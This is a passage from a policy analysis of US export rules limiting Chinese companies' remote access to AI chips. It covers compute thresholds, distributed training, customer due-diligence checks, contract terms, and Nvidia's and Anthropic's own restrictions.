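The gap between the limit and the computing power leading developers use will probably widen, since the amount used to train their largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But the models that fit under the limit will also improve. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours to train as DeepSeek-V3, on better chips, and performed no better. DeepSeek-V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1. A limit could therefore have stopped a company from matching the best models of 2024 with Meta's methods but not with DeepSeek's.

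These times cover only the final training run. DeepSeek says its figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, which can use a great deal of computing power. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more computing power to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, although GPT-5's final run was smaller. A company with only 757 chips would have to stop experimenting for five months to train a model like V3. The large Chinese developers have other chips in China, so they could run the experiments there and the final run abroad, or the reverse.

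### Fine-tuning

The limit hardly affects fine-tuning. DeepSeek's post-training of V3, which turned the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000 H800-hours, or less than 7 hours on 757 chips. A company that wants a specialized model can also download DeepSeek's V4 Pro instead of training its own. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens of the company's data would take about 3 hours at 35 percent utilization.

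Reinforcement learning takes longer. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model toward the better ones. DeepSeek reported in September 2025 that developing its reasoning model R1 from V3 had cost $294,000 in chip time. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, that is 147,000 H800-hours, or 8 days at the limit. Developers have since spent much more on reinforcement learning, but even a run a hundred times as large as V3's post-training would take only four weeks.

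A military contractor that can adapt a published model to interpret radar images or plan logistics probably needs fewer than 757 H100s. The limit matters to companies that want to build such a model from scratch.

### Running a finished model

How much inference a company can do below the limit depends heavily on the model and the task. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives rates for DeepSeek's own service, which uses groups of 32 H800s to process users' input and groups of 144 to generate answers. Each chip in an input group handles up to 9,213 tokens a second, more than half of them already stored from earlier requests. Each chip in an output group generates 1,850 tokens a second on average.

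Four groups of each kind total 704 chips, which is under the limit. Together they would produce about 1.07 million tokens a second, or 92 billion a day. That would serve 18 million people if a typical user received 5,000 tokens of answers a day. Demand is uneven over the day, so 9 million is more realistic.

Chips produce far fewer tokens when the inputs are long. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reports a peak of 226 tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek with long inputs on Nvidia's GB300 racks. An operator can rent out three of those racks, with 216 chips, without a license. At that rate they would produce about 4.2 billion tokens a day, less than a twentieth of the amount above, even though the chips are much newer. An AI agent working through large codebases could easily use a million tokens a day, so the three racks might support about 4,000 agents.

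TPP is a poor guide to inference performance even when the chips are the same. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis measured the B200 in ordinary eight-chip servers and in GB200 racks, which join 72 of them with very fast links. *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports that the racks produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip when each user received 125 tokens a second. Four racks would therefore produce up to 3.8 times as much as 333 B200s in separate servers, despite having a lower total TPP, because chips in ordinary servers spend too much time waiting for one another.

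Nvidia has also run the MLPerf industry benchmark on four GB300 racks, one more than the limit allows. StorageReview reports that the four racks produced millions of tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1. Three racks would presumably produce about three quarters of that.

A small company could therefore run a good chatbot or an internal service from one data center without a license. But the limit constrains the largest consumer services. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, which it used for research and to serve about a billion users. ByteDance could not serve that many users from 757 H100s, though it can run inference in China on weaker chips or on the H200s it may buy.

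### Capacity at one moment

The limit caps computing speed but not how long a company can use the chips, so a longer lease provides more total computation. In a year, 757 H100s provide 6.6 million chip-hours, enough to train DeepSeek-V3 twice. A five-year lease provides 33 million, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

A company that wanted to train V3 faster could rent 10,000 H100s for 12 days, but the operator would need a license. The company would use the same amount of computing as the one with 757 chips for five months, and would pay about the same at a given price per chip-hour. A limit in chip-hours would apply equally to both.

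Restricting speed still has some effect, since a company that needs 14 months to train the equivalent of V4 Pro will release it after competitors have released newer models. Slow training also leaves fewer chances to correct mistakes. But the delay does not matter for inference, which normally runs continuously on a smaller cluster.

### Renting from several unlinked providers

A company that rents 757 H100s from each of ten unlinked operators has 7,570 chips to use. How useful they are depends on whether the work can be split into separate pieces.

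Inference is easy to split across sites, because each site can run its own copy of the model and answer different users. Experiments and separate fine-tuning jobs are also easy to split. So is much of reinforcement learning, because different sites can produce the model's attempts at tasks while one site adjusts the model. The startup Prime Intellect did this over the internet with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, using more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Producing the attempts took four times as much computing power as adjusting the model. For all this work, ten unlinked clusters are nearly as good as one cluster ten times the size.

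A single large training run is hard to divide among sites because they have to exchange so much data. Usually, every site gets a full copy of the model and a share of each batch of data. Each site works out how its share would change the model, and the sites must combine their results before starting the next batch. V3's training took about 235,000 batches, so 7,570 H100s working as one cluster would finish one roughly every 6 seconds. But the combined changes for a 671-billion-parameter model, at 32 bits each, would take more than an hour to exchange over a 10-gigabit business internet connection. This is not a problem inside a data center, where links between servers carry tens of gigabytes a second, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet.

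Private fiber would solve the problem, but it is expensive. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a run on 23 US sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated cable and finds that it would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. But sites that share one run over their own fiber are close to BIS's description of linked data centers, so private fiber would not help a restricted company stay under the limit.

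### Training over the internet

Alternatively, the sites can communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches before combining its changes with the others'. In tests, sites trained for up to 500 batches between exchanges with a small loss of quality. Shrinking each number in the exchange from 32 bits to 4 cuts the traffic by another factor of eight.

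In the V3 example, this would mean about 47 minutes of training followed by a 9-minute exchange over the same 10-gigabit connection. A later version of the method overlaps the two, which could avoid most of the delay. So ordinary connections between data centers are probably fast enough, if the 500-batch interval works on a model this large.

The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch, going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6. The same curve gives a factor of about 1.6 for ten sites. Ten clusters of 757 H100s would therefore train V4 Pro in a little over two months, instead of the 14 months one cluster would need, and a model of GPT-4's size in about five months. A run like Grok 4's would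 take a hundred operators and nearly a year.

Nobody has published a run near those sizes. The largest that Epoch had found by December 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, so V4 Pro would take at least 15 times as many. INTELLECT-1, one of these runs, trained a model with 10 billion parameters. Its contributors' machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. The model performed about as well as a conventional model trained with similar computing power. The most powerful network running in December 2025, Covenant AI's Templar, was training a 72-billion-parameter model at more than three times the rate of 757 H100s at 35 percent utilization.

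Research in 2026 has mostly tackled the losses on small models:

- In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate chips over the internet. It and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch performed comparably to centrally trained ones.
- In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026), researchers cut communication by more than 95 percent on models of up to about a billion parameters. Training over 300-megabit connections took no longer than over 100-gigabit ones.
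- The method in *SPICE* (2026) has each site exchange fewer numbers with more of the other sites. This limits the loss of quality as sites are added but does not remove it.
- For fine-tuning, the method in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) matched or exceeded ordinary training over slow links.

A large Chinese company would be in a better position than most of these projects. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes big cloud companies that split a run among their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. A company renting from ten operators falls between the two. It would have ten reliable clusters with fast internal links, whereas INTELLECT-1 relied on volunteers. Epoch doubts that internet projects will reach the scale of the leading developers this decade, mainly because they can't gather enough chips.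 ByteDance has the money to rent them, so its difficulties would be finding operators with 757 H100s to spare and keeping the sites from counting as linked.

Spreading a training run over five or ten providers therefore looks feasible for a model of about V4 Pro's size, with a loss of perhaps a third of the computing power, though nobody has shown it at that scale. Few large developers would train their main model this way, because a company that has received even a tenth of the 75,000 H200s it is reportedly allowed to buy under license can do the run at home in one building. It would get more from its small clusters abroad by using them for inference, experiments and reinforcement learning, which lose almost no computing power when divided among providers.

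## How can a chip seller or data center find out who the customer is?

A seller or data center can usually establish a customer's legal name and registration in a day, and can often trace its ultimate parent from public documents. Finding an owner who wants to stay hidden, or learning who a reseller's customers are, is much harder. The limit of 12 million aggregate TPP applies only to restricted companies, so an operator can't tell whether it is over the limit until it knows which of its customers are restricted.

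### What BIS expects sellers to collect

Before November 2026, a chip seller could mostly take a buyer's word. In its general know-your-customer guidance, a supplement to the EAR, BIS tells sellers they don't have to check a customer's statements if there are no red flags, unless another part of the EAR requires it. Sellers may not deliberately avoid learning the facts, because BIS can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

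Under the remote-access rule, a seller to a foreign data center has to ask questions even if nothing looks wrong. According to National Law Review, BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers, keep it on file, and be able to hand it over. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers.

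If a data center doesn't answer the seller's questions, that is a red flag, whether the data center is evasive or is honest but has poor records. Unless the seller resolves the red flag, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use.

BIS asks for "sufficient information", which leaves sellers to decide how much is enough. One seller might accept a signed statement that the data center screens its customers, while another might demand the full customer list with ownership charts. The signed statement would be hard to defend in an investigation, but a data center will not want to give its customer list to a company that also supplies its competitors. An outside auditor could read the customer files and report to the seller, although BIS might still want the underlying records.

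The checks also cover more companies than the license requirement does. Suppose a Shanghai investment fund owns 30 percent of a Singapore startup. The data center should discover the fund, but the startup is probably not restricted, because neither it nor an ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. In that case, the startup could be restricted if the fund also had the right to appoint most of its directors.

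### The checks, one by one

The seller first checks the customer's identity. A registration number, an address and proof that the signer may act for the company are normally enough, and the seller can then search US government lists for the names. Finding no match proves little, because the headquarters test covers every company based in China and most of them are on no list. Chinese companies have no single official English name, so it is safer to ask for the 18-character code that China assigns to each registered business.

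An extract from the company registry confirms that the customer exists, when it was formed and who its directors are. In Singapore, the extract also lists the shareholders, and anyone can buy one for a few dollars. But registries mostly record what companies tell them, and a shell company formed last month can have a valid extract.

To find the ultimate parent, the data center can trace the customer's shareholders upward or read its audited accounts, since international accounting standards require a company to name its parent and whoever ultimately controls it. The top company may be registered somewhere other than its headquarters. The top holding companies of Alibaba and ByteDance are registered in the Cayman Islands, which is not a D:5 destination, but the groups are run from Hangzhou and Beijing. Annual reports and the location of senior managers are better evidence of where a company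 is headquartered.

A group can also move its headquarters or separate from its parent. National Law Review says BIS wrote the ownership wording to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips, was reportedly part of a Chinese gaming company until 2023.

Beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control a company. Many countries keep registers of them, but in Singapore and Malaysia these are largely closed to private companies, so a data center has to ask the customer for a declaration. The registers usually leave out anyone with less than about a quarter of the shares, so five relatives with 20 percent each would not appear. Someone whose shares a friend holds under a private agreement would not appear either. Britain's public register used to accept almost anything,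 and in 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old.

Payment records are harder to fake. Renting 757 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $13 million a year, so a new company with no sales needs outside funding. The data center can compare the name on the paying account with the name on the contract and ask for financial statements or loan documents. This fails if a parent company has already funded the customer with share capital, because the payments then come from a local account in the customer's own name.

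No document can prove how a customer will use the chips, so the data center can only judge whether the stated use is plausible. A company that says it will train language models, for example, should have engineers who can do that. False statements do get past large suppliers. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the servers would end up.

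If the customer is a reseller, the operator needs to know who the reseller's customers are. The reseller may consider their names a trade secret that its contract doesn't require it to reveal, and those customers may be resellers themselves.

All these answers can go out of date during a five-year lease. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking whether an acceptable use has changed since the chips were installed. An operator can repeat the ownership checks once a year and whenever a new account starts paying the bill, the customer is sold or the number of rented chips jumps. With yearly checks alone, a Chinese group could buy a customer in January without the operator noticing until December.

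### The red flags of May 2025

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the day BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, gives sellers a list of warning signs. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) describes the list as illustrative and as an addition to the older red flags in the EAR, which include a buyer with little business background, a buyer who is evasive about how the goods will be used, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

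In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on shipments routed through other countries, disguised end users and misuse of data centers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*. BIS advised sellers to check when a customer was incorporated and who its parent companies are. Red flags include a customer that never received advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and paperwork that leaves the final recipient unclear.

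The October 2022 red flag is sensible because a company that suddenly starts buying after the controls begin could be standing in for a Chinese buyer. But it is weak because most of the AI data centers in Johor were also built after 2022, so nearly every legitimate customer there would raise the same flag.

BIS's threshold for looking more closely at a data center is 10 megawatts, enough to power about 7,000 H100s. That is more than nine times the number of H100s that now exceeds the remote-access limit. A seller that looked closely only at sites above that threshold would miss a 2-megawatt data center with 1,400 H100s rented entirely to one Chinese company.

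A more useful red flag is a data center that can't show it has the power, cooling and space for what it has ordered. Two thousand H100s need about 2.8 megawatts, so if the building has a 1-megawatt connection, most of the servers must be going somewhere else. The electricity contract is better evidence than anything the buyer writes, because it comes from a utility with no interest in the sale. This check only helps catch smuggling, though, since a data center that runs all its chips on site for restricted customers would pass.

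A&O Shearman noted that BIS's May 2025 policy statement named non-US cloud providers, while earlier rules and guidance had mentioned only US ones. BIS advised them to get assurances about how the chips would be used, but it did not yet presume that a seller without answers had knowledge.

### From a server maker to Hangzhou

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker gets an order from a data center in Johor that already runs 4,000 H100s. The data center rents 300 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai game company. It rents another 1,500 to a Singapore reseller, which rents 500 of them to a small Singapore company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Hangzhou.

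The two restricted companies have 800 H100s between them, which is over the limit if BIS counts their chips together. None of the companies has all the facts needed to work this out.

| Company | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | The order, the site and whatever the data center shares about its customers | The reseller's customers, and any rentals agreed after delivery |
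| Data center | Both of its own contracts, its tenants' payments and the number of chips each rents | Who is using the reseller's 1,500 chips |
| Reseller | Its customer's registration, payments and use of 500 chips | The game company's 300 chips |
| Customer | Its own parent and its real plans | The data center's other tenants |

The reseller looks clean in the data center's file because local people own it and it pays from a local bank. The reseller could find the Hangzhou parent by tracing its customer's shareholders. If the shares belong to a Hong Kong holding company, for example, Hong Kong's public registry would list that company's shareholders. But the reseller may not bother, because 500 H100s are well under the limit and it doesn't know about the other 300.

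The server maker then asks the data center what checks it has run on its customers. If the reseller won't name its customers, the data center can't answer fully, and the server maker is presumed to know about a prohibited use. A shipment to Malaysia now needs a license whatever the answers are, unless the data center has a US parent. If the data center were in Osaka instead, the server maker's questions might be the only check on the order.

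The data center can avoid some of this work by counting every chip it can't account for as rented to a restricted company. Here that gives 1,800 H100s, which is far over the limit. But if the reseller rented only 400 chips, the total would be at most 700, or 11,082,400 aggregate TPP. The data center would then be under the limit whoever the reseller's customers were, and it could show the server maker the arithmetic instead of a list of names. It would still need to check its largest tenants against the 50 percent test in the older control.

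This method lets an operator focus on the few customers large enough to matter, and it doesn't depend on anyone telling the truth. But it doesn't help a data center that rents most of its chips to resellers.

### The proposal for US cloud providers

The US government's first attempt to make cloud companies identify their customers was a response to hacking. According to the law firm Steptoe, President Trump signed an executive order on January 19, 2021, directing the Commerce Department to require US providers of rented servers to identify their foreign customers and keep records.

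Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying know-your-customer rules to AI in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to cover only the developers of the most advanced models, and adjust it over time. Providers would check customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk ones. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to hire people able to run the scheme and to persuade other countries to adopt it. Their main argument was that a provider can limit a customer's computing power and cut it off at any time, neither of which is possible once a chip has been sold.

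President Biden signed an order on AI later that month, and in January 2024 BIS proposed a rule based on both orders. US providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, verify the customer's identity, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers training large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule had no size threshold for identity checks, so it would have covered a student in Jakarta renting one small server. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported that BIS asked for comments on the minimum standards for verification and record-keeping.

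Much of the industry's response was hostile. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, wrote that the proposal had "a number of fatal flaws" and would harm internet users' privacy. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the proposal would be ineffective and would make US cloud companies less competitive. The Institute for Security and Technology preferred an option in the proposal under which providers with good programs for deterring abuse could be exempt from the identity checks. The institute was studying whether groups of providers could run such programs together.

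BIS had not finished the proposed rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's 2021 order still provided a legal basis, but the proposal appears to have stalled. Because the November 2026 rule covers only data centers abroad, a Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia may face fewer required checks than one that rents 800 in Johor.

Later work has developed the idea more than it has tested it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Egan and others, 2024) argues that providers could identify customers, keep records and verify customers' activities for regulators. It does not test whether customer checks catch people who lie.

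Investigating a large customer should cost little compared with the rent it pays. A $20,000 investigation of a company renting 757 H100s would cost about 0.15 percent of a year's rent. Spending that much on a customer who pays $500 a month would make no sense, which is a good reason to prefer Egan and Heim's threshold to the 2024 proposal.

### How often do such checks fail in banking?

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and the record is not encouraging. The most direct test involved firms that set up companies for other people. International standards require these firms to identify their clients too. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent thousands of emails to such firms in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification,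 and in 22 percent it did not ask for any identity documents.

Firms like these produce many of the documents a data center would rely on. A Johor operator could confirm that all of a Singapore customer's documents are genuine even though nobody has ever verified who controls the company.

Governments are not much better at finding out who really owns a company. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reported in 2022 that about half of the countries it had assessed had the necessary laws, but only about a tenth were effective at identifying the real owners. These figures describe national systems, so they don't show how often a single careful check fails.

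Comparing data centers to banks is too pessimistic in one respect. A data center may have only a few dozen customers that rent enough chips to matter, so it can spend more on checking each one than a large bank with millions of customers can. A money launderer can also try thousands of banks, but few operators have 757 H100s to spare, and even fewer can offer a developer 10,000 chips in one place. It is also hard to give an innocent reason for needing a cluster of that size.

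In other respects, data centers are worse placed than banks to check their customers. Examiners inspect banks' customer files, and banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities. Ordinary data center operators have no such supervisor, and the remote-access rule contains no general duty to report a suspicious customer. US banks also have clearer instructions, which require them to identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a corporate customer, plus one person who controls it. BIS gives no percentage in the wording of its ownership check, so an operator that used the banks' threshold could miss a 20 percent Chinese shareholder that BIS expected it to find.

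Banks have also kept profitable customers that they should have turned away. Danske Bank's small Estonian branch handled about €200 billion of payments for foreign customers between 2007 and 2015, many of them suspicious, despite internal warnings. A data center can depend on a single customer far more than a bank does. If a tenant that pays most of the rent is vague about who owns it, the operator could lose that tenant by pressing for a clearer answer.

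## Can contract terms or license conditions stop a restricted user?

Contract terms can help a data center drop a restricted company it has already identified, but they do little against a customer willing to lie. A BIS license is stronger because breaking its conditions violates US law, and BIS can use it to require reports and limit quantities before any violation occurs. But BIS can only attach conditions to transactions that need a license, and it depends on the companies involved for much of its information.

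### Standard cloud contracts

The acceptable-use terms in a cloud contract set out who may use the service and for what. In 2025, the published terms of the big US cloud companies covered export controls mostly in general language. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest of them, required customers to comply with US export and sanctions law and to promise that neither they nor anyone who owned or controlled them was on a government list of sanctioned or restricted parties. Google Cloud forbade customers to resell its services or to use them in ways that broke export control laws or caused someone else to break them. Oracle, which rents chips to ByteDance in Johor, made customers promise to follow US export law and left them responsible for managing their users' accounts in different countries.

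The AWS warranty does not exclude most restricted companies, because it refers to government lists and not to where a company is headquartered. For example, a Shanghai game company's subsidiary in Singapore could sign it truthfully.

These contracts restricted very few kinds of work. Google and Oracle banned cryptocurrency mining, though Google allowed it with approval. Mining is a common use of hijacked or fraudulently opened accounts, which cost providers money, so providers will restrict a workload when they have a commercial reason. But none of the three companies' general terms limited the size of the AI models a customer could train.

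Published terms are a better guide to small customers' contracts than to those of the tenants that matter most here. Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave, a US company, rent most of their capacity to a few very large customers under negotiated contracts. The agreements between the Johor operators and their main tenants are also private, and may contain much stronger ownership terms than the published ones, or none at all.

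A general promise to obey export law also fits the remote-access rule badly, because Section 744.24 puts the duty to get a license on the seller, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer. A restricted company that rents 800 H100s from an unlicensed operator may therefore have broken neither the rule nor its promise. It may not know that the operator is over the limit, since the total can include other tenants' chips. Google's wording is better on this point because it also covers causing someone else's violation. An operator is safer still if the contract requires the customer to state specific facts, such as who its owners are and how many chips it will use, and treats a false statement as a breach.

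### What an operator can do about a breach

An operator can usually suspend the customer's access, terminate the contract or claim damages. Suspension is the most useful because it is fast. Under its 2025 agreement, AWS could suspend an account immediately if the customer's use might be fraudulent or expose AWS to liability. To terminate for an ordinary material breach, it generally had to give the customer 30 days to fix it. Ten thousand H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in 12 days, so a customer with that many chips could finish training and download the model before losing access.

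Damages compensate the operator for a loss it can prove. The operator might find that nobody will sell it new chips, which could cost it far more than the rent, but many cloud contracts cap liability at about a year's fees. A shell company may also have no money to pay damages. The operator can ask for a large deposit or a guarantee from the customer's parent, although the companies most likely to lie about their parent will be the least willing to provide a guarantee. It can't just set a penalty for lying, because courts in Singapore, for example, will not enforce a fixed sum that punishes the customer instead of estimating the loss.

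Terms also bind only the companies that sign them. Some data center operators provide only space, power and cooling for servers that their tenants own. Robson (2025), in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, warned that these operators may have assumed US export controls did not concern them, but can face liability through tenants or even sub-tenants. Such an operator has no contract with a sub-tenant in Beijing, so it can act only against the tenant, perhaps by cutting power to servers that innocent customers also use.

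BIS is not a party to the contract and cannot sue to enforce it. A contract term has no effect if the operator ignores a breach, and the operator has a financial reason to do so. But a written warranty still gives an operator that relied on it some evidence that it was deceived, and a tenant that signed one can't claim that nobody asked. The EAR also forbid false statements made to bring about a controlled shipment or transfer, including statements that reach BIS through another company, so a lie in a private contract can violate US law.

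### Nvidia's 51 percent instruction

Nvidia has more power over data centers than the data centers have over their tenants, because the data centers need Nvidia's next shipment. On November 3, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to customers from outside China. The newspaper cited five people with knowledge of the matter, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

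Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that Nvidia's sales force and regional teams passed on the instruction, apparently without any official document. It applied to providers worldwide but only to new contracts. Libertad Digital's *Nvidia limita el acceso de China a sus chips* (2026) adds that Nvidia introduced it over the summer as a precaution against criticism from US lawmakers and others, according to two of the newspaper's sources.

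It is not clear what the 51 percent measures. Most accounts refer to 51 percent of a provider's services or business, while TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* describes it as a share of revenue. A provider that also sells web hosting could meet a revenue target while renting nearly all its AI chips to Chinese companies.

Even measured as a share of chips, the limit would leave Chinese companies a lot of computing power. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the limit BIS set later that month. But for small providers, Nvidia's condition can be stricter than BIS's. If a provider with 1,000 H100s rents 350 each to two unrelated Chinese companies, their combined 11,082,400 TPP is below BIS's limit and neither company uses more than half of the data center, but the provider has rented 70 percent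 of its capacity to Chinese customers.

Nvidia's figure resembles the 50 percent test in BIS's reading of the 2023 control, which BIS published about two weeks after the report. As Holland & Knight quotes it, BIS's test applies to one company's share of one data center's computing power, whereas Nvidia's condition seems to apply to a provider's whole business. A provider could fill its Johor site with one Chinese tenant and still meet Nvidia's condition if it had enough European customers in Frankfurt, but under BIS's reading the chips in Johor would have needed a license.

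At least some providers seem to have taken the instruction seriously. TechRadar reports that a Singapore-based cloud provider said it was struggling to find enough customers outside the United States and that the condition would hurt business "if strictly implemented". That wording suggests the provider was not certain Nvidia would hold it to the number. The threat was credible because Nvidia had already cut the number of Asian companies approved to buy its AI chips by more than half during the year.

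Nvidia can enforce an oral condition without a court by declining the customer's next order. But nobody outside the company can check whether it is applying the condition, and Nvidia can relax it without telling anyone. Nvidia also earns money on every chip it sells, and said in its statement that US policy encourages clouds "to win business everywhere they can". Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* described the instruction's effectiveness as unclear. There was little time to find out, because BIS's own rule came the same month and the instruction did not affect existing leases.

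### Anthropic's ownership ban

Anthropic has had ownership terms for longer, although they cover access to a finished model, not to chips. The company already did not offer Claude in China. In September 2025, it also barred companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries it doesn't serve, wherever the customer operated. This meant a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary could no longer sign up legitimately.

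In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. They often connected through commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models. One of these networks ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

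That works out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough for each to look like an ordinary customer. The term gave Anthropic the right to close the accounts but did not help it find them. Anthropic found them from patterns across many accounts, such as shared internet addresses and similar requests. The figures and the attribution to the three companies are Anthropic's own, and nobody can tell how many accounts it missed. The figures are therefore not evidence of how many Chinese companies obeyed the ban. Most may well have, since a listed company with auditors and a legal department has good reasons not to sign a false declaration.

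Doing the same thing with rented chips would be much harder. Anyone can open an account for a model with an email address and a payment card, whereas a rental of hundreds of chips is large enough to justify the operator meeting the customer. But a reseller could still sign the contract in its own name, as in that scheme, and pass the service on to companies the provider has barred.

### Writing terms for the remote-access rule

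A restricted company may lawfully rent chips below the limit, so an operator doesn't have to ban such companies. It does need contract terms that let it correctly count the chips they rent. The hardest things to define are who owns the customer and who actually uses the chips.

For ownership, a clause might read:

> "Restricted Company" means a company that (a) has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or (b) is controlled by, or at least half owned in total by, one or more such companies, directly or through others. A company's headquarters is where its senior managers run it, wherever it is registered. "Control" includes any power to appoint most of the directors or to direct the business under a contract, loan or private agreement. The Customer warrants throughout the term that it is not a Restricted Company, except as it has disclosed in writing, and will notify the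 Provider of any change within two business days.

This definition is deliberately broader than BIS's. Two Shanghai funds that each own 30 percent of a startup are probably not its ultimate parent, but together they would make it a Restricted Company under the clause. The reference to private agreements covers a friend who holds shares on someone else's behalf. The clause won't reveal that arrangement, but it makes hiding it a breach. The continuing warranty and the duty to report changes apply if the customer is sold during the lease.

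BIS's ownership check has no minimum percentage, so an operator should also ask for a list of smaller shareholders, perhaps everyone above 10 percent. A company listed on a stock exchange can't name all its shareholders, so the operator has to set some threshold.

The second clause has to cover both resale and work done for someone else, since BIS's limit applies to access "to or for" a restricted company. Legal 500 suggests that operators ask who the contractual customer is and who ultimately benefits from the computing. A clause might read:

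> The Customer must not let another person use the rented chips, or use them to train, adjust or run a model for another person, without the Provider's written consent. The Customer must first disclose that person's name, its ultimate parent and the largest number of chips it could use at one time. Each such person must sign terms at least as strict as these, which the Provider may enforce directly. The Customer does not need consent for a person who only receives a model's output, unless that person accounts for more than 5 percent of the Customer's use.

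The last sentence of the clause lets a company run a chatbot without getting the operator's consent for every user. But it would let 20 affiliated companies each buy just under 5 percent of the output, so the operator would also have to treat companies with the same parent as one. The clause includes the number of chips because the operator needs it for the calculation, and the cautious approach is to count the maximum number a user could reach.

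Some providers ban resale entirely instead of requiring resellers to pass the same terms on to their customers. A ban is simpler to write and enforce, but it excludes honest resellers, which find customers for the operator, and gives dishonest ones a reason to describe their clients as their own staff. Passing the terms on lets honest resellers operate openly. English and Singapore law both let a contract give a company that isn't a party to it the right to enforce it, so the operator could enforce the terms directly against a reseller's customer that had signed them, but not against one that hadn't.

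The operator also needs a right to suspend access on reasonable suspicion, without owing compensation if the suspicion is wrong. Large tenants will resist this because a mistaken suspension could ruin a training run that cost millions of dollars, and a competitor might start a false rumor to cause one. As a possible compromise, the operator could save the state of the run, suspend it for a few days while an outside auditor reads the ownership file, and refund the rent if the customer is cleared.

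The contract should also cover logs and audit rights. The operator's billing records show how many chips each account held and when, and the contract should require the customer to keep matching records of who used its accounts. Finding out what the chips were doing is harder and depends on what the operator can measure.

The contract must also let the operator pass this information on. Cloud contracts usually promise confidentiality, but the server maker may need the data center's customer files to show BIS that it didn't know of a prohibited use. If the tenant hasn't agreed to disclosure, the operator has to choose between breaking the contract and losing its supplier. The EAR generally require parties to keep export records for five years, so the disclosure terms should last at least five years after the lease ends.

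### Privacy law and China's anti-sanctions law

Customer checks involve personal data, including directors' passports, the names of beneficial owners and records of which employees logged in and from where. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process such data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU or member-state law, so a Frankfurt operator can't rely on the EAR. It would need another legal basis, such as its legitimate interest in keeping access to chips, and could collect and keep only the data it needs. A request from BIS would not by itself justify sending the files to the US.

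China's rules are stricter. Its Data Security Law forbids organizations there to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement authorities without government approval. A customer's parent company in Hangzhou may therefore refuse to open its records to an auditor who will share them with BIS, even if it has nothing to hide.

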